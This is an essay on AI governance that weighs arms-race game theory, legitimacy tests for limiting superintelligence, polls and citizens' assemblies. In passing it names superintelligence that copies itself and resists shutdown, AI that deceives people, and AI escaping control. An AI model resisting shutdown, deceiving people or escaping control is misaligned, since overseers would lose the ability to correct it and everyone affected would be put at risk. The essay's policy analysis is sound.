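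Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks governments should find it easy to agree on a ban on superintelligent AI. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that no one can control. The owner of a nuclear weapon decides how it is used, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He wants Britain to ban its development at home first and then build a coalition for a global ban.

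If Browne is right about the danger, his conclusion follows. When q is 100 per cent, a country that races alone can expect nothing, and winning is no better than losing. But governments may not believe him. Trump considers fears about AI overblown, and Condon quotes him as saying that people who want to stop American progress do so "because we're leading China by a lot". Others may accept that AI is dangerous but still fear a rival's success almost as much as a disaster, which is high enmity in Armstrong's model. Anthropic maintains that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules.

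A single doubter can be enough to start a race. Suppose one government puts q at 20 per cent and another puts it at 60. The first will race whatever the other does. The second knows this, and by its own figures it can expect 4 if it holds back and 8 if it races. It therefore races too, even though it thinks the two of them have an 84 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With more countries or companies involved, at least one is more likely to be a doubter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. If ten developers were able to build a superintelligence and each had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refused would be only 60 per cent.

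Governments that agree about the danger may still doubt each other's compliance, and the Soviet germ-weapons programme gave them reason to. They need more trust when the danger is less extreme. If both put q at 60 per cent, each should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 22 per cent chance that the other will. If both put q at 50 per cent, that threshold rises to 60 per cent. Inspectors who could count chips and visit data centres might provide that much confidence, but they couldn't persuade a government that thinks the risk is small. Browne's proposed British ban would show other governments that one country takes the danger seriously enough to go first. It would give them much less evidence of what the United States or China would do, and those are the countries most of them are worried about.

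## Who has the standing to set a limit

If Britain or the United States banned superintelligence, people elsewhere could accept every argument for the ban and still ask who gave that government the right to decide. As the political philosopher David Estlund wrote in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A government may be right without being entitled to impose its answer, like the resident who worked out the right speed limit and put up his own sign. A government can also have authority when it is wrong, which is why drivers should generally obey a speed limit that parliament has set a little too low, even while they campaign to raise it.

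Four tests help to show whether somebody is entitled to set a limit on a technology:

1. The people affected have a say.
2. The decider understands the technology and its risks.
3. The decider doesn't profit from one answer rather than another.
4. People can revise the decision later.

### Where the tests come from

The case for giving people a say rests on the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have some part in making it. Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that if four men propose to a woman, her choice will affect all of them deeply, but none of them gets a vote. Her choice is about her own life, though, and none of the men had a right to marry her. Strangers have a right not to be killed, so a developer who puts their lives at risk can't call the decision private. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle, taken literally, would let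 nearly everyone in the world vote on nearly everything. That result is much less absurd when the decision is about a technology that might kill everyone.

The competence test fits Rawls's idea of *public justification*, which requires basic laws to rest on reasons that citizens with different ideals could accept. Officials must therefore give reasons that others can examine, and Rawls let them rely on uncontroversial science. A minister who bans a drug because she has a bad feeling about it gives the patients who wanted it no reason they can examine.

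The tests about profit and revision draw on Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as *non-domination*. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Power stops being domination only when the people under it can force whoever holds it to respect their interests. A decision-maker who profits from one outcome has a motive to ignore those interests, and people's objections have little effect if they can't reverse the decision. Pettit's account applies to companies as well as states.

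### The people who build AI

Five days after Amodei called for pacing the frontier, the political scientist Dave Karpf replied that Amodei was the wrong person to do it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei, despite his worries, did not delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

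Karpf is especially doubtful about putting outside evaluators inside companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job there, and cites a critic who says Anthropic can take away any power that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has over it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had this kind of inside access, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. These terms give the evaluators more independence than Karpf feared, but Anthropic still granted the access voluntarily.

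A proposal can be good even if it benefits the person who makes it. An honest distiller who supports a ban on poisonous spirits will gain customers from it, but the ban will also save lives. Karpf's objection is therefore a weak reason to reject Amodei's ideas, though it is a strong reason to have someone else choose among them.

Developers can reply that they know the risks best. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Pachocki, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

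The letter's signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They said that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes an estimate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed the letter. The signers were too few to show what most employees think, but they included several of the people in charge of research. Mowshowitz also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought the letter much too mild. Soares said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge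 had a 2 to 20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapse, somebody would close it at once.

The signers were providing information more than setting a limit themselves. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should settle the pace of progress, and that this is impossible unless the public has the information it needs. But in September, within two months of the employees' request for government action, the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter asking the companies to negotiate a pacing framework themselves, because AI would probably move faster than governments.

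OpenAI has a partial answer to the profit test because a nonprofit controls its safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the company, says the nonprofit must account for the Hugging Face break-in, including how OpenAI supervised the model and how soon it resumed training. Even a board with no financial interest depends on information from employees, many of whom own shares.

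### What a scientific consensus could settle

The 2025 Statement proposes scientific consensus as one condition for lifting a ban on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had endorsed it by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. If every researcher agreed that a particular system had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, they would have settled the size of the risk, but not whether to take it. A woman with untreatable cancer and her healthy son could both believe the figure, yet she might want the system built and he might not.

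Governments and scientists already divide the work this way on climate change. Scientists estimate what 1.5 or 2 degrees of warming would do, and governments chose those figures as targets in Paris in 2015. If scientists also chose the targets, they would be using their authority on the atmosphere to decide how much hardship other people should accept.

It is also hard to say whose agreement would count. Many of the researchers who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. Excluding them would lose their knowledge, but they have a financial interest in the outcome. The biologists who warned about mirror life were more convincing because some of them had been working towards creating it and had a career reason to stay quiet.

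### Parliaments and international bodies

An elected legislature is much better at giving people a say and revising decisions, because voters can replace its members and it can repeal its own laws. It can also hire experts. But the United States has only about 4 per cent of the world's people, and an AI that escaped control there would endanger the other 96 per cent. A ban might also delay a cure they need, so people abroad have grounds for complaint whichever way Congress votes.

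International law sometimes recognises complaints like these. In 1941 a tribunal considered a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged farms in Washington State. It held that no country has the right to let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another. But Canada had agreed to arbitration, and the farmers could show the damage. People who fear a laboratory on another continent may have no court to go to, and by the time they can prove the harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

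An international body could represent more of the people affected. In 2023 OpenAI proposed one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. But such a mandate can be weak. The nuclear agency's inspectors rely on governments to let them in, and the agency refers violations to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can block a response. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but only to inform governments.

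Giving an international body more power would make other faults more serious. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many of the governments represented never won a free election. A purely advisory body can't dominate anyone, but it can't enforce a limit either. If no country could overrule or leave the body, it might enforce a limit very well, but it would fail the test about revision.

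### What the public wants

Polls can show what people want, but they don't authorise anyone to act. The table compares four American polls on the pace of AI, from Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
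|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | Americans | Create AI slowly and get it right first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly, despite mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | American adults | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
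| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% right |

The wording probably affected the results. The Axios question makes going slowly more attractive by associating speed with mistakes. Labow's question is the most neutral, and a clear majority still thought AI was moving too fast.

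None of these four questions is about how capable AI should finally become. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, comes closer. It covered "superhuman AI", defined in much the same way as superintelligence. Most respondents wanted a limit, but only 30 per cent wanted a permanent one, saying that nobody should ever develop it. Another 34 per cent wanted it developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Only 16 per cent preferred normal business processes or the fastest possible development.

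Americans agree much less about who should decide. In Balara's poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Results differed in other polls that mentioned independent experts. In Bryson Gillette's poll, people favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations over technology companies, which came fourth. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry. The industry may have led Balara's poll partly because the alternatives were politicians.

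People who want more regulation don't necessarily trust those who would write it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But in Labow's poll on which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent trusted neither. People trust companies even less. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters of young Americans don't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI.

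### Whether the public knows enough

Bryson Gillette tested what people knew about current AI systems. Among those who scored highest, 79 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored lowest. This counts against any claim that voters want limits because they don't understand AI. But the test asked whether AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who worry about AI may have found it easier. People who called themselves advanced or expert, by contrast, were more open than most to unrestricted development.

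In August 2026, Anthropic compared the public's expectations of AI with those of its own employees. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 10,980 American adults and 1,334 staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 39 per cent of the adults and 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

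In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups seem to disagree less about what powerful AI would do to jobs than about how soon it will arrive. If the staff are right, most voters underestimate both the cures they might give up and the dangers they might face. But the staff's careers, and often their money, depend on fast progress, so voters shouldn't simply adopt their forecast.

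A better approach is to inform people before asking them. In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about AI's benefits and about the fears of developers and others before asking what they wanted. A *citizens' assembly* goes further. Organisers choose members by lot, and the members question experts and debate with one another for several days or weekends. Belgium convened one on AI in 2024, with sixty members. An assembly can lead to a binding decision, as in Ireland, where 99 members recommended allowing abortion in 2017 and voters lifted the constitutional ban in a referendum the next year. But whoever chose the experts and wrote the question for an assembly on AI would have great influence over the answer.

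### OpenAI's promise of a democratic decision

OpenAI's 2023 statement called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI. It also argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and might require global surveillance, and concluded, "So we have to get it right." OpenAI was offering people a say over the bounds after deciding for itself whether to build superintelligence.

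In 2023 OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for ways to collect public input, and in 2025 it asked about a thousand people in different countries how its models should behave. These projects dealt with how AI should act and didn't let anyone vote on how capable it should be.

The company has since repeated the ideal several times. In April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) warned against leaving power in the hands of a few. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that his remedy was to give people access to AI, which OpenAI could keep providing. In August he said that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI also wants an international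 body that could slow AI development. But when the company proposed actual limits in November 2026, it asked laboratories to agree on them, as Constantin reports, and did not say who would ask society or count the answers.

*What 81,000 people want from AI* describes Anthropic's interviews with its users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and fears. Anthropic can learn a great deal from these interviews, but people who don't use its products weren't interviewed, and the company was free to ignore what it heard.

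### Patients, poorer countries and people not yet born

Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure can ask why healthy people should make her wait. Many people take her interest seriously. *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (新智元, 2026) reports that in another Anthropic survey, of 51,993 Americans, 48 per cent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Most of Axios's 77 per cent who would accept delayed breakthroughs probably weren't waiting for one.

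Her claim is strongest when she would bear the risk herself. Since 2018 American law has let dying patients try some drugs that regulators haven't approved, because a failed drug hurts only the person who takes it. She can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of her neighbours, but she does have a strong complaint against a limit that also blocks safer systems. One of Anthropic's interviewees said that Claude had helped to diagnose an illness that doctors had misdiagnosed for more than nine years, and that help required nothing close to superintelligence.

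People in poorer countries didn't set the pace of AI, and many will face its dangers long before they profit from it. They may also suspect that a limit would preserve the lead of the countries that reached it first. The nuclear treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons and required all other members to forgo them, which is why India has never signed it. A Nigerian entrepreneur told Anthropic that using AI better might help him escape living hand to mouth. A ceiling on the most capable systems would still let him do that, and would give his country time to catch up. A rule that let only existing laboratories own large computers would make catching up harder. The nuclear treaty also promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a limit on AI would be easier to justify to Nigerians if richer countries made a similar promise and kept it.

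Future people can't vote, so someone has to speak for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them. A commissioner for AI would have to guess whether people in 2200 would rather inherit the technology or a limit on it. Those people could lift a limit they disliked, but they might be unable to withdraw a superintelligence, or it might prevent them from ever existing. This difference favours waiting, though not for people who fall ill in the meantime and might have been helped by the technology.

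### Whether building needs consent too

These people could complain that others had imposed a limit without asking them, but they could equally complain that companies were building superintelligence without asking them. One answer is that only forbidding needs a justification. A government that forbids something threatens people with fines or prison, while an inventor merely uses her freedom. If she needed everyone's consent, one stubborn person could stop any invention. A baker doesn't need permission from the rival whose customers she will attract, even if he goes bankrupt.

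The opposite answer is that building can also impose on people. The rival baker loses only customers, who were free to leave, but a company that builds a superintelligence may risk the lives of people who never bought anything from it. Pettit would add that if a company can decide whether everyone lives, people are already under its power, however kind its directors are. If a government stays out, the company decides for everyone.

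The opposite answer is better where there are good grounds to fear a catastrophe. Even people who put liberty first usually make an exception for harm to others. But this answer doesn't justify making every software developer ask for permission, because most programs put nobody's life at risk. It also can't require everyone's actual consent, since any one person could then block either building or a ban. Builders and legislators can both reasonably be said to owe the public a decision by someone who comes close to passing the four tests. Altman and Brockman say that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control, but their proposal doesn't yet put anyone outside the industry in a position to hold them to it.

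Nozick, a libertarian, thought that people who forbid a merely risky activity should compensate those whom the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who may not drive and has to pay for taxis. By that reasoning, countries that limit AI would owe patients more spending on other medical research, and would owe poorer countries a share of the AI that remained legal. Builders would also owe compensation for harm they caused, but nobody would be left to pay or receive it if AI caused human extinction. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment that the limit delayed can't be compensated either, so a legislature that imposes a limit should have to show regularly that the danger still justifies the delay.
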